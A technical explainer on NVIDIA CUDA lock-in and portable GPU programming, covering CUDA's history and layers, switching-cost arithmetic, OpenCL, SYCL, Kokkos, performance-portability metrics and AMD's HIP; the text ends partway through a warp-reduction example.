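# CUDA lock-in and portable GPU programming: what interoperability would require

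## What CUDA is and why leaving it costs money

CUDA is NVIDIA's software platform for programming its graphics processors. A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Chip makers first built GPUs to draw video games, but GPUs are also very good at training and running neural networks, because that work comes down to repeating a few arithmetic operations over huge arrays of numbers. CUDA includes a programming language (an extension of C++), a compiler, a driver, libraries of routines, and tools for finding errors and measuring speed. NVIDIA makes it only for its own chips.

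Other companies sell or rent chips for the same work, including AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. All such chips, including NVIDIA's, are usually called accelerators. A buyer who finds a cheaper alternative to NVIDIA's chips still has to replace the software underneath the AI program, check that the results are right, and repeat much of that work whenever the chips or the models change. Economists call these expenses switching costs, and they call it lock-in when the costs keep a customer from changing suppliers.

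NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, together with a compiler for the C language. The name stands for Compute Unified Device Architecture, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Launches New Architecture for Its Graphics Chips*. Until then, scientists who wanted to use a GPU for arithmetic generally had to express the problem as a graphics task. A beta version for the GeForce 8800, a gaming card, was available for download by February 2007 (CGW, 2007). Later that year NVIDIA released version 1.0 alongside Tesla, its first line of products for computing. Version 1.0 also supported ordinary gaming cards down to the GeForce 8500 GT, according to NVIDIA's release notes. With version 1.1, NVIDIA included CUDA in the normal display driver, so people who had bought a recent card for games could also run CUDA programs. By March 2008, Nickolls, Buck, Garland and Skadron could list programs for computational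 chemistry, sorting, physics and sparse matrix problems in ACM Queue. Deep learning researchers began using CUDA a few years later, when the software and hardware were already in place.

### How a GPU runs a program

A CUDA program starts on the CPU, which NVIDIA calls the host. The host sends work to the GPU, called the device, in the form of kernels. A kernel is a small function that many threads run at once, each on its own share of the data.

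The standard first example is vector addition, which takes two lists of numbers and adds them pair by pair. On a CPU, a programmer would write a loop that goes through the list. In CUDA the programmer writes the body of the loop once and starts one thread for every pair. The version below follows the example in NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*, for lists of 1,024 numbers:

```
__global__ void add(float* a, float* b, float* sum, int n)
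{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        sum[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}

add<<<4, 256>>>(a, b, sum, 1024);
```

The last line launches the kernel with 4 blocks of 256 threads. Every thread runs the same code, and the first line of the body calculates which element each thread handles. Counting from zero, thread 10 of block 2 gets 2 × 256 + 10 = 522, so it adds the two numbers at position 522. The test `i < n` is needed when the list does not fill the blocks exactly. With 1,000 numbers, for example, the last 24 threads do nothing.

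These few lines need a lot of supporting code. The host program reserves memory on the GPU, copies the two lists there, launches the kernel, waits for it to finish (a launch returns before the work is done) and copies the sum back. Each step is a call to a CUDA function such as `cudaMalloc` or `cudaMemcpy`. NVIDIA's sample ends by adding the same lists on the CPU and comparing the results. It accepts a difference of up to 0.00001, for reasons that matter a great deal when a program moves to another chip.

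According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a GPU contains tens or hundreds of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units and fast memory. The GPU assigns each block to one SM. With some exceptions, no block may depend on the result of another, so the blocks can run in any order, at the same time or one after another. The same program therefore runs on a laptop with a few SMs and on a data-centre chip with well over a hundred.

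Inside a block, the threads run in groups of 32, which NVIDIA calls warps. All threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same moment. When an `if` sends half of them one way and half the other, the hardware switches off one half while the other works, which wastes time. A programmer can write correct code without thinking about warps, but writing fast code requires it, and much fast code has the number 32 built in.

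Memory access affects a kernel's speed as much as arithmetic does. Each thread keeps its own variables in registers, the fastest storage. The threads of a block can exchange data through shared memory, which is small and sits inside the SM. All SMs can reach global memory, the large bank of chips attached to the GPU, but this takes far longer, and reaching the host's memory takes longer still. Vector addition uses each number only once, which leaves little to optimize. Because matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, uses each number many times, a good kernel reads small tiles of the two matrices into on-chip memory and does as much work on them as it can while fetching the next tiles.

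The right tile size depends on how many registers and how much shared memory an SM has, and both differ between chip generations. A kernel won't start if it needs more registers than exist, and it leaves arithmetic units idle if it uses too few. The choices that make a kernel fast on one chip can therefore make it slow on another, even when both come from NVIDIA.

### One matrix multiplication, from Python down to the chip

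Most AI researchers write Python in a framework, most often PyTorch, and few write kernels. In PyTorch, `torch.matmul(A, B)` multiplies two matrices, and the call passes through several layers of software before any arithmetic happens.

The first is PyTorch's dispatcher, which *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher* (ezyang, 2020) describes as, at first glance, "just a glorified if statement". It checks, for instance, whether the matrices are in an NVIDIA GPU's memory, and calls the code for that case. For matrix multiplication, that code uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library and the default in PyTorch's *torch.backends* (2020). On a copy of PyTorch built for AMD chips, the same Python line calls one of AMD's libraries instead. Other operations use other libraries, such as cuDNN for convolutions, the basic operation of image-recognition networks.

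cuBLAS holds many kernels for the same multiplication and picks one by rules of thumb. *Performance Issue*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, gives a glimpse of this. A user was multiplying a 32 × 3,072 matrix by one with 3,072 rows and four million columns on an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. A profiler showed that about 65% of the recorded time went to kernels labelled for the generation before the A100, and the user had measured clearly better speed from the newer ones. Could PyTorch be told to use them? It could not, came the reply, because cuBLAS makes that choice. In the end the user found the cause: the older kernel ran whenever the numbers of the input matrix did not lie next to each other in memory.

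NVIDIA wrote these kernels in CUDA C++. The compiler, nvcc, turns them into PTX, a language of simple instructions for an idealised processor that nobody manufactures. In PTX the vector addition above becomes a couple of dozen lines that work out the thread's position, compare it with the length of the list, load two numbers, add them and store the result. A second program, ptxas, then translates the PTX into machine code for one generation of GPU. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* compares this with ordinary compilers, many of which also use an intermediate language. A finished program or library can carry machine code for several generations plus a copy of the PTX.

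Finally, the driver loads machine code that suits the chip, or compiles the PTX if no such code exists, and the kernel runs. NVIDIA compiles cuBLAS beforehand and ships it without the source code. A PyTorch user can therefore train a model for years without seeing any CUDA code, while depending on CUDA for every multiplication.

Large models need many GPUs, and exchanging data between them requires another library. In the most common form of training, each GPU works on different examples, and after every step the GPUs must add up their results so that each holds the same total. Programmers call this operation AllReduce, and NVIDIA's library for it is NCCL. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the library in detail. NCCL can arrange the GPUs in a ring, where each passes data to its neighbour, or in a tree. It also selects one of three ways to send the data. The first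 takes about 6 microseconds per hop and reaches nearly the full bandwidth of the link. The second takes about 1 microsecond but reaches only 25 to 50% of the bandwidth. The third takes about 2 microseconds and reaches about 95%, but it requires hardware that never splits or reorders a 128-byte write, and NCCL turns it off where that isn't guaranteed.

NCCL is open source, and AMD used this to build RCCL, a port with the same core algorithms, according to *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020). But Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, called NCCL's internal design "largely opaque" and found the choice of algorithm and the handling of buffers poorly documented. A rival can copy the functions from the published source code, but it is harder to learn why the settings were chosen and what they should be on a different network.

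Programmers also need to see what the chip is doing. A profiler such as NVIDIA's Nsight records which kernels ran and for how long. Without one, the forum user would never have noticed the wrong kernel. Debuggers pause a program mid-kernel, and checkers catch threads that write outside their memory. A platform can run AI programs without good tools like these, but making those programs fast and correct takes much longer.

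### What holds the user at each layer

Code is the most visible thing tying companies to CUDA. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes millions of lines of code and internal workflows that companies have built around CUDA. Companies vary enormously in how much of this they own. A company that has written its own kernels has to rewrite or translate all of them to leave CUDA, while one that works entirely in PyTorch may have almost nothing to rewrite.

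That second company depends on the tuned libraries instead. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) explained in *cuDNN* why NVIDIA built one for deep learning. Each framework had its own hand-written kernels, which took up most of the running time, and developers had to optimise them again for each new chip. A shared library would spare them that work. When the team added cuDNN to Caffe, a popular framework at the time, a standard model ran 36% faster, with little change to Caffe's existing code. The library helped users, and probably helped them more because it was so easy to adopt, but it also moved the hard part of the work to NVIDIA. A rival now has to match cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL and several smaller libraries, and a single slow or missing routine can hold up a whole model.

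Tests are easier to overlook. A company that has used NVIDIA chips for years has tests whose expected outputs and error tolerances all come from those chips. Some of these tests will fail on a new accelerator, and an engineer has to find out whether each failure is a serious bug or a harmless difference in rounding.

Developer skills are another reason leaving CUDA costs money. NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes a Forbes figure of more than 4 million CUDA developers. The source is promotional, and the figure surely includes many people who have never tuned a kernel, but no other accelerator has a comparable hiring pool. An engineer who knows how to interpret profiler results on an NVIDIA chip starts almost from scratch on another vendor's chip.

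The last tie is a habit shared across the industry. People who write AI software support NVIDIA first because they and their users have its chips. Lattner (2025), in *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?*, argues that NVIDIA encouraged this on purpose by designing its libraries alongside the frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. Lattner runs Modular, which sells an alternative to CUDA, and so has an interest in this account, but signs of the pattern are easy to find. In PyTorch, the switch that selects an attention library for AMD chips is under `torch.backends.cuda`. New methods tend to appear with a CUDA version, and users of other chips wait for a port or write one. NVIDIA describes the same cycle, in which developers invent algorithms, NVIDIA tunes its libraries for them, and everyone who already owns the chips benefits.

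CUDA lock-in hinders even very large companies that try to sell alternatives. Internal Amazon documents named CUDA as a main obstacle to the adoption of the company's Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to Business Insider reporting relayed by 凤凰网科技.

### Five kinds of compatibility

Companies that offer a way to leave CUDA usually call their product compatible with it. "Compatible" can mean at least five things, and a product may well provide only one of them.

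Source compatibility means that the same source code compiles for the other chip. Binary compatibility means that the compiled program runs there unchanged, which matters when nobody has the source. Library compatibility means that the other platform offers the same routines with the same behaviour, including rarely used options. Numerical compatibility means that the results match, either bit for bit or within a stated error. Performance compatibility, which most engineers call performance portability, means that the program runs close to the best speed the other chip can reach.

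NVIDIA does not provide all five even among its own chips. Binary compatibility, for example, is limited. Every NVIDIA GPU has a version number for its capabilities, and NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that machine code made for version 8.6 also runs on 8.9, but not on 8.0 or 9.0. A program that includes PTX can run on chips that did not exist when it was compiled, which is how an application from 2018 can run on a 2025 GPU. NVIDIA guarantees machine code compatibility only for files that its own tools produced and that nobody has altered.

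A CUDA program's numerical results can change with the version of the toolkit or the NVIDIA GPU it runs on. According to a passage from the manual that a user quotes in *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, cuBLAS guarantees identical bits only for the same toolkit version on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of SMs. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a programmer called Icey ran the same program with the same inputs on two kinds of NVIDIA GPU and got sums that differed by about 0.000015 or 0.00003.

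Both GPUs were working correctly. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in the first rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Kernels for different chips divide up a long sum differently and so add in a different order. NVIDIA offers a way of summing that fixes the order and gives the same result on all its architectures, but most code does not use it. A rival chip's results should therefore be judged against an error limit rather than by bit-for-bit agreement with NVIDIA's, and someone has to choose that limit for each program.

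Chetlur and colleagues tested cuDNN on five convolution layers with two generations of NVIDIA chips. It reached 23 to 35% of theoretical peak performance on the older Tesla K40 and 30 to 51% on the newer GTX 980, and users did not have to retune anything. The paper reasonably calls this performance portability, but it is portability only between NVIDIA chips, and it depends on work by NVIDIA's engineers.

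A ported program can compile, run and give correct answers, but at a tenth of the speed it should have. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to try something out, but it is useless to a company with a large computing bill. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much slowdown a user can accept.

### When switching pays

Suppose a buyer would spend an amount B on NVIDIA hardware for some workload. A rival chip costs r times as much as NVIDIA's and delivers a fraction e of its speed on that same workload. To get the same work done, the buyer needs 1/e rival chips for every NVIDIA chip, and so pays B × r/e. The saving, as a share of B, is

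s = 1 − r/e

Switching saves money when B × s exceeds the combined cost of porting and maintaining the software. The price r should include electricity and other running costs if these differ between the chips.

In an example with invented numbers, the rival chip costs 70% of NVIDIA's price and reaches 85% of its speed, so r = 0.7 and e = 0.85. Then s = 1 − 0.7/0.85, or about 0.18, which means the lower speed reduces the 30% discount to about 18%. If the software work costs $3 million, with $1 million for the port and $1 million a year for two years of upkeep, the buyer breaks even at about $17 million of hardware spending.

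The result is very sensitive to e. With the same price and the same software bill:

| Speed relative to NVIDIA (e) | Saving (s) | Break-even hardware spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 30% | $10 million |
| 0.85 | 18% | $17 million |
| 0.80 | 12.5% | $24 million |
| 0.75 | 7% | $45 million |
| 0.70 | 0% | never |

Some badly tuned kernels can be enough to move a buyer down two rows of the table. NVIDIA can have the same effect by cutting its price, and it has room to do so, since its gross margin was 71.1% in fiscal 2026, according to CE Report's *NVIDIA announces financial results for fourth quarter and fiscal 2026*. A 10% cut would raise r from 0.70 to 0.78 and the break-even point in the example from $17 million to about $35 million.

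A buyer can read r off a price list, but e is specific to the buyer's own workload. The buyer learns it only after doing a good part of the port and spending much of the money.

Large buyers gain the most from leaving CUDA, because the saving grows with the number of chips, while the software bill depends mostly on how many different programs need porting and hardly at all on how many chips they run on. In the example, a company that would have spent $1 billion on NVIDIA hardware saves about $176 million on chips and pays $3 million for porting. It can also afford a trial port that fails. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have spent years building software for their own chips, according to 凤凰网科技. A start-up with a budget of $2 million would save about $350,000 on chips and owe the same $3 million. It would save money overall only if someone else, such as the chip maker, a cloud provider or an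 open-source project, had already paid for most of the port.

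## OpenCL and SYCL, the open standards

Companies could share the cost of leaving CUDA by agreeing on one programming interface for all their chips. Programmers would write each kernel once, and every chip maker would supply a compiler and driver for the shared interface. The industry has tried this with two standards, OpenCL and SYCL. Both are still in use, but AI companies rarely train or run large models with either.

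### Why AI developers did not adopt OpenCL

Apple developed OpenCL in 2008, with Lattner as one of the lead engineers, then handed it to the Khronos Group, a non-profit consortium that publishes open standards. An OpenCL kernel does the same job as a CUDA kernel, but the programmer writes it in a separate dialect of C. The host program usually passes the kernel's source code to the driver at run time, and the driver compiles it for whichever chip is present. The same program can therefore run on GPUs from several makers, an ordinary CPU or the signal processor in a phone, if each maker's compiler handles the code properly.

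Lattner, writing in 2025 as head of the rival firm Modular, blamed much of OpenCL's failure in AI on how its committee worked. The members were competitors, so a company with a new hardware feature kept it secret until the chip shipped, then offered it through its own extension, and discussed a shared version only once the feature had become common. Programmers who used such an extension tied their code to one brand of chip. Apple itself replaced OpenCL with its own interface, Metal, because it wanted to add features such as C++ templates faster than the committee could agree on them.

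The drivers were also uneven. Apple gave Khronos a specification without a complete working implementation, so each company wrote its own, and Lattner thinks the conformance tests were too weak to keep the implementations consistent. Optional features add further differences, sometimes within a single company's range. Intel lists 64-bit floating-point arithmetic for its data-centre GPUs but not its consumer GPUs, and only the consumer GPUs support images that a kernel can both read and write.

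For AI, OpenCL's lack of access to matrix units was probably worse. NVIDIA has put these units, called Tensor Cores, in its data-centre GPUs since 2017, and they do most of the arithmetic in a modern neural network. OpenCL still has no finished standard for using matrix units. Its working group published a draft extension in 2026, developed with Arm, Intel and Qualcomm, according to a summary on daily.dev. The extension lets the threads of a sub-group (OpenCL's word for a warp) jointly hold a tile of a matrix and multiply it. Vulkan, the graphics interface that Khronos also maintains, had a similar extension in 2023, according to Phoronix's *OpenCL Introducing Cooperative Matrix Extensions For Machine Learning*.

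OpenCL also came without an equivalent of cuDNN, so the developers of TensorFlow or PyTorch would have had to write and tune their own kernels for every chip.

Lattner estimates, without giving a benchmark, that programs often run five to ten times slower with OpenCL than with CUDA or another vendor's own software. *Meganeura* (Malyshau, 2026), which describes a small AI system that runs through Vulkan and Metal, provides some evidence on how much of the gap comes from the interface and how much from missing kernels. Malyshau compared the system with PyTorch on five kinds of device, using five fairly small models. On a separate AMD graphics card, four of the five models ran within 10% of PyTorch's speed when producing outputs, and three trained faster than in PyTorch. Training went less well on NVIDIA and Apple hardware. Across all the devices, the median training run at full 32-bit precision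 took 1.8 times as long as PyTorch's, and the worst run with reduced-precision shortcuts switched on took 4.6 times as long. Malyshau traced the largest gaps to particular kernels and found no limit in the graphics interfaces themselves. This suggests that an open interface can come close to the speed of vendor software if someone writes all the kernels.

### The case for OpenCL

Lattner overstates the decline when he writes that NVIDIA's support for OpenCL faded and "then vanished". NVIDIA describes its driver as conforming to OpenCL 3.0, though conformance requires little beyond version 1.2 because 3.0 made most later features optional. NVIDIA supports all of 1.2 and a few of the later features.

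The standard's maintainers defend its slow pace. In *OpenCL*, Ashbaugh (2026), an Intel engineer speaking for the working group, told users that version 3.1 contained "very little that is truly new" and that this was a good thing. In this view, companies should try out new features as extensions, and the core standard should adopt them once many chips support them, so that programmers can count on everything in the core. Version 3.1 requires support for sub-groups, which highly tuned AI kernels often use. It also requires drivers to accept SPIR-V, an intermediate language that does for OpenCL roughly what PTX does for CUDA but belongs to no single chip maker. The SPIR-V requirement makes it easier for other languages to reach the hardware through OpenCL.

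This policy suits software that has to run on many devices for many years, but it works badly for AI. In 2026 the group was still developing extensions for bfloat16 and 8-bit floating-point numbers, which AI developers already used widely.

OpenCL remains useful outside the data centre. Lattner himself calls it hugely successful on Android and in specialised chips such as signal processors. Ashbaugh cites Adobe's video editor Premiere Rush, which has 200,000 lines of OpenCL kernel code and runs on Android through a layer that translates OpenCL into Vulkan. Some AI work uses OpenCL too. The 2026 programme of IWOCL, the annual OpenCL and SYCL workshop, included a talk on speeding up llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers and phones.

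Khronos Group also actively maintains the standard. *The OpenCL™ SPIR-V Environment Specification* (2026) reached version 3.1.1 on 22 May. Ashbaugh expected wide adoption of 3.1 during the year and named Arm, Imagination, Intel and Qualcomm among its implementers, but not NVIDIA or AMD.

### SYCL, oneAPI and the UXL Foundation

SYCL began as a group inside the OpenCL committee, according to Intel's *Stronger Together*, and Khronos introduced the standard in 2014. It is "single-source", with kernels and the code that launches them in the same C++ file, as in CUDA, so one compiler can check that the two fit together. SYCL later got its own committee, partly so that compilers could bypass OpenCL. For an NVIDIA GPU, a SYCL compiler can produce PTX and leave the rest of the compilation to NVIDIA's driver.

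The two main SYCL compilers are Intel's DPC++ and AdaptiveCpp, from Heidelberg University. Intel built oneAPI, its collection of programming tools, around SYCL and added the libraries that OpenCL had lacked: oneDNN for neural networks, oneMath for linear algebra and other mathematics, and oneCCL for communication between chips. These correspond roughly to Nvidia's cuDNN, cuBLAS and NCCL. Some AI researchers with Intel GPUs use SYCL through PyTorch without knowing it. *Intel GPU & CPU Enabling Status and Feature Plan* (2026) reports that PyTorch's version of FlashAttention, a fast method for computing a central operation of language models, relies on a SYCL library when it runs on Intel GPUs.

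The specification and libraries now belong to the Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Unified Acceleration Foundation Forms to Drive Open Accelerated Compute and Cross-Platform Performance* calls it an evolution of the oneAPI initiative. Lattner suspects that the foundation is open in name only and that Intel, which competes with the other members, controls it in practice. His suspicion is reasonable, since Intel started the project and is still the only chip maker with a complete SYCL product of its own. However, AdaptiveCpp gives users a compiler that Intel does not control.

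### Converting a CUDA kernel to SYCL

Intel also offers a tool that reads CUDA source code and writes SYCL. SYCLomatic is the open-source version. The kernel below shows what such a tool has to do. It adds up 1,024 integers and is a simplified form of an example that Marowka (2026), in *Evaluating SYCL as a Unified Programming Model for Heterogeneous Systems*, uses for testing. Each block copies its 256 numbers into shared memory. One thread then adds them up and puts the result into a common total, which starts at zero. In CUDA:

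```
__global__ void add_up(const int* v, int* total)
{
    __shared__ int tile[256];
    int j = threadIdx.x;
    tile[j] = v[blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + j];
    __syncthreads();
    if (j == 0) {
        int part = 0;
        for (int k = 0; k < 256; k++) part += tile[k];
        atomicAdd(total, part);
    }
}

add_up<<<4, 256>>>(v, total);
```

In SYCL, where `q` is the queue that sends work to the chip:

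```
q.submit([&](sycl::handler& h) {
    sycl::local_accessor<int> tile(256, h);
    h.parallel_for(sycl::nd_range<1>(1024, 256),
                   [=](sycl::nd_item<1> item) {
        int j = item.get_local_id(0);
        tile[j] = v[item.get_global_id(0)];
        sycl::group_barrier(item.get_group());
        if (j == 0) {
            int part = 0;
            for (int k = 0; k < 256; k++) part += tile[k];
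            sycl::atomic_ref<int, sycl::memory_order::relaxed,
                sycl::memory_scope::device,
                sycl::access::address_space::global_space> t(*total);
            t += part;
        }
    });
});
```

The arithmetic is identical, and most of the rest has a direct counterpart. `__syncthreads()`, which makes every thread wait until the whole block has copied its numbers, becomes `group_barrier`. The launch differs because CUDA takes the number of blocks and SYCL takes the total number of threads, so 4 becomes 1,024. The addition to the total needs the most new code. Two blocks might update the total at the same time, so both versions use an atomic operation to keep either addition from being lost. CUDA programmers write `atomicAdd`, while SYCL programmers have to state the ordering rule, which threads it covers and the kind of memory.

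A converter can handle function names, index calculations and simple kernels well, but how much work it leaves for the programmer depends heavily on the program. *Porting numerical integration codes from CUDA to oneAPI* (2023) reports that Intel's tool required few manual additions and explained in comments what to do. *Gaining Cross-Platform Parallelism for HAL's Molecular Dynamics Package using SYCL* (2024) reports mixed results for a package with about 4,300 lines of CUDA. The tool converted the chosen kernels but none of the code that launched them.

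SYCLomatic did worse on Ouroboros, a library that manages memory on the GPU. According to *Dynamic Memory Management on GPUs with SYCL* (2025), the tool converted perhaps half of the code, and the result did not compile. It failed on the atomic operations and wrote all index calculations for three-dimensional grids, as CUDA does, although the library also had to handle one and two dimensions. The programmer changed nearly all of the converted code by hand.

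Some CUDA features have no close match in SYCL. *VaultxGPU* (2026) found no SYCL equivalent of CUDA's constant memory, a small area for values that all threads read, and had to use slower global memory. It also had to check the size of every large table, because some Intel drivers limit each memory allocation to about 4 GB.

Converted code still needs tuning, and SYCL offers several ways to write the same operation, which can differ greatly in speed. When Marowka multiplied matrices on an Intel GPU, one of SYCL's styles for parallel loops was 22 to 43 times faster than another. SYCL programmers can also manage memory in two ways, with buffers, which specify in advance the data a kernel needs, or with pointers, as in the example above. When Marowka left the copying to the system, summing a list on the GPU took up to 4.2 times as long with pointers as with buffers. In a similar test, copying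 the data explicitly removed the difference. The compiler dated from 2023, so current versions may do better, but a programmer who converts a kernel line by line could easily pick the slow option without noticing.

### Kokkos in scientific laboratories

Scientific laboratories often keep a simulation program for decades and run it on successive supercomputers from different makers. Many American laboratories use Kokkos, a C++ library from the US Department of Energy. Scientists write their loops and arrays with Kokkos functions, and the library passes them on to CUDA, AMD's HIP or SYCL, depending on the machine. It also arranges the arrays in memory to suit the chip. *Performance Portability Explained* (Hörold, Mania and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kokkos, unlike SYCL, needs no special compiler.

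On an NVIDIA machine, a Kokkos program still depends on CUDA, but the CUDA-specific code is in a library that other people maintain. The laboratory can therefore move to AMD chips by choosing a different setting and testing again. Support for Intel chips is less certain. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) describes a program for simulating metals that used the CUDA and HIP versions of Kokkos, but still calls the SYCL version experimental. Most AI developers get similar protection from PyTorch, which is probably why few of them use Kokkos.

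### Measuring performance portability

Developers of portable software long made vague claims about speed, such as "nearly the same" performance as native code. Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, proposed a single number instead. It starts with the program's efficiency on each platform, meaning its speed as a fraction of the best speed on that same platform. (The e in the break-even calculation was different, since it compared a rival chip with NVIDIA's.) For n platforms with efficiencies e₁ to eₙ, the score is the harmonic mean:

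P = n / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

If the program fails on any of the platforms, the score is zero.

A program with efficiencies of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.6) = 2/2.78 = 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75. The score compares total running times. If the best program for each machine takes an hour to do a job, the portable program takes 67 minutes on one machine and 100 on the other. The best programs therefore take 120 minutes in total and the portable program takes 167, and 120/167 is 0.72.

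The score depends on what counts as the best speed. Pennycook and colleagues allow either the chip's theoretical peak or the fastest known program for the task. One of their invented examples scores 100% against the fastest known program but 16% against the theoretical peak. The score depends just as much on the choice of platforms. The same invented program scores 71% on three platforms and 43% when they add a fourth on which it is slow.

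Accordi, Beltrame and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Portability of Out-of-Kernel Optimizations on GPUs*, applied the harmonic mean to a program that estimates how well drug candidates fit a protein. They had versions in CUDA, HIP and SYCL and ran them on a GPU from each of the three big makers, with a set of 500,000 compounds. For each combination of version and chip they searched for good settings first. They then ran each test five times, dropped the first run and averaged the others. The table gives the speed of each version relative to the fastest one on the same chip:

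| Version | NVIDIA GH200 | AMD MI250 | Intel Max 1550 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.99 | does not run | does not run | 0 |
| HIP | 1.00 | 0.91 | does not run | 0 |
| SYCL | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

SYCL's clear win depends on including Intel's chip in the test. On the NVIDIA and AMD chips alone, HIP would score 0.95 and SYCL 0.68. SYCL's 1.00 on the Intel chip also means little, because no other version ran on it. Accordi and colleagues call their measurements preliminary because they used an earlier version of the program.

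A SYCL program can run faster than a CUDA one on NVIDIA hardware, so running at about half speed is not inherent to SYCL. *SYCLDB* (2026) compared database queries handwritten in SYCL with an existing CUDA program on an NVIDIA L40S. The SYCL queries averaged 8.33 milliseconds and the CUDA ones 15.88. Hörold and colleagues tested seven portable systems, including SYCL and Kokkos, on part of a climate model. On any given GPU, most performed within a factor of two of one another, and their ranking changed with the GPU, problem size and numerical precision. These are database and scientific programs, whereas a language model spends much of its time on matrix multiplication, where a SYCL kernel has to compete with cuBLAS.

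The metric also doesn't measure the programmers' work. A team that maintains three separate versions and uses the fastest on each chip would score a perfect 1.00 in the table above. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023) points out that the metric deliberately carries no penalty for separate code. A company deciding whether to leave CUDA has to account for that work separately.

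### SYCL in 2026

SYCL is still changing. In *SYCL*, a 2026 talk for the working group, Applencourt reported eight official extensions to the current standard, SYCL 2020, and plans for a simpler successor. Revision 12 of SYCL 2020 followed on 6 August, according to the references in *SyclKittens* (2026), a paper on writing AI kernels for Intel GPUs. Qualcomm is working on a SYCL compiler for its own chips. The UXL Foundation counts seven active projects.

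The successor may break existing programs. The group is considering whether to phase out buffers, which it considers hard to implement and little used. But Marowka recommends buffers as the best choice for portable code.

Installing SYCL is also harder than it should be. Hörold and colleagues had to build AdaptiveCpp themselves on almost every system, and Intel's compiler needed separate add-ons for NVIDIA and AMD chips. Intel is trying to fix this by adding SYCL to LLVM, the open-source compiler project that much of the industry relies on. As of April 2026, a test program that only has to print "hello, world" from an Intel GPU was "not quite working yet" (Ashbaugh, *SYCL Everywhere*, 2026).

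## AMD's HIP and ROCm, a near copy of CUDA's interface

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, copied CUDA's programming interface almost call by call, renaming the calls, rather than wait for a standards committee. The result, HIP, consists of a dialect of C++ and the functions that control the GPU. HIP is part of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA as a whole, which also includes a compiler, libraries and profilers. CUDA programmers can read HIP code straight away. But because NVIDIA designs the original, AMD usually has to catch up with features that NVIDIA's customers already use.

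### Renaming the calls

The vector addition kernel shown earlier is valid HIP without changes. `__global__`, the thread and block numbers and the `<<<4, 256>>>` launch are the same in CUDA and HIP. Only the host program changes. `cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc`, `cudaMemcpy` becomes `hipMemcpy`, and so on.

AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* describes two hipify tools that make these changes automatically. The simpler one, hipify-perl, finds and replaces CUDA names, so it works even on code that does not compile. The more powerful hipify-clang analyses the program as a compiler would, but it needs correct code and an installed copy of CUDA. In AMD's example, a scan of one of NVIDIA's sample programs finds 15 convertible CUDA references in 512 lines of code and gives no warnings.

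The tools also convert calls to NVIDIA's libraries, most of which have an AMD counterpart:

| Job | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | cuBLAS | hipBLAS, rocBLAS |
| Fourier transforms | cuFFT | hipFFT, rocFFT |
| Sparse matrices | cuSPARSE | hipSPARSE, rocSPARSE |
| Neural network operations | cuDNN | MIOpen |
| Communication between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |

Where a library has two versions, AMD recommends the one whose name begins with "roc", which it has tuned for its own chips. A library with a matching name can still lack some of the original's functions. hipBLASLt, another AMD library for matrix multiplication, gained support for complex numbers only in November 2026, according to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026).

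The same release added `hipModuleEnumerateFunctions`, which lists the kernels in a loaded file and has a CUDA namesake, `cuModuleEnumerateFunctions`. Staying close to CUDA sometimes makes work for AMD's existing users. AMD's *ROCm 7.0.0 release notes* warn that changes to make HIP more portable were incompatible with earlier versions, so some users would have to recompile their programs.

HIP once ran on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, so a team could maintain one program for both. An old version of AMD's *HIP Porting Guide* calls HIP "just a thin layer over CUDA" on NVIDIA machines. The current guide describes HIP only as an interface for AMD GPUs.

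### Where renaming fails

Hipify does not run the converted program or check its results (*Porting Applications to HIP*, training slides from ENCCS, a Swedish supercomputing centre). It also can't convert PTX instructions written directly into a kernel, or the program's build scripts.

Some code converts and compiles but means something different in HIP. A CUDA programmer can write `__launch_bounds__(256, 2)` to tell the compiler that a block has at most 256 threads and that at least two blocks should fit on an SM at once. In HIP, the second number counts warps per execution unit (a subdivision of AMD's version of an SM). By AMD's formula, the correct value on a chip with 64-thread warps is 2 × 256 / (64 × 2) = 4. If the programmer leaves the 2 in place, the compiler may give each thread too many registers, so fewer threads can run at once.

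The width of a warp causes worse trouble, because it can make the answer wrong. AMD calls its warps wavefronts, and on many of its chips they have 64 threads. Suppose that every thread in a warp holds a number `x`, and the program needs the sum. A fast method for NVIDIA chips, here with HIP's function name, is:

```
for (int offset = 16; offset > 0; offset /= 2)
    x += __shfl_xor(x, offset);
```

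The function `__shfl_xor` lets two threads exchange values without going through memory. With an offset of 16, thread 0 trades with thread 16, thread 1 with thread 17, and so on. Each thread then adds the number it received to its own. If every `x` starts at 1, the values grow like this:

| Step | Offset | `x` in every thread |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
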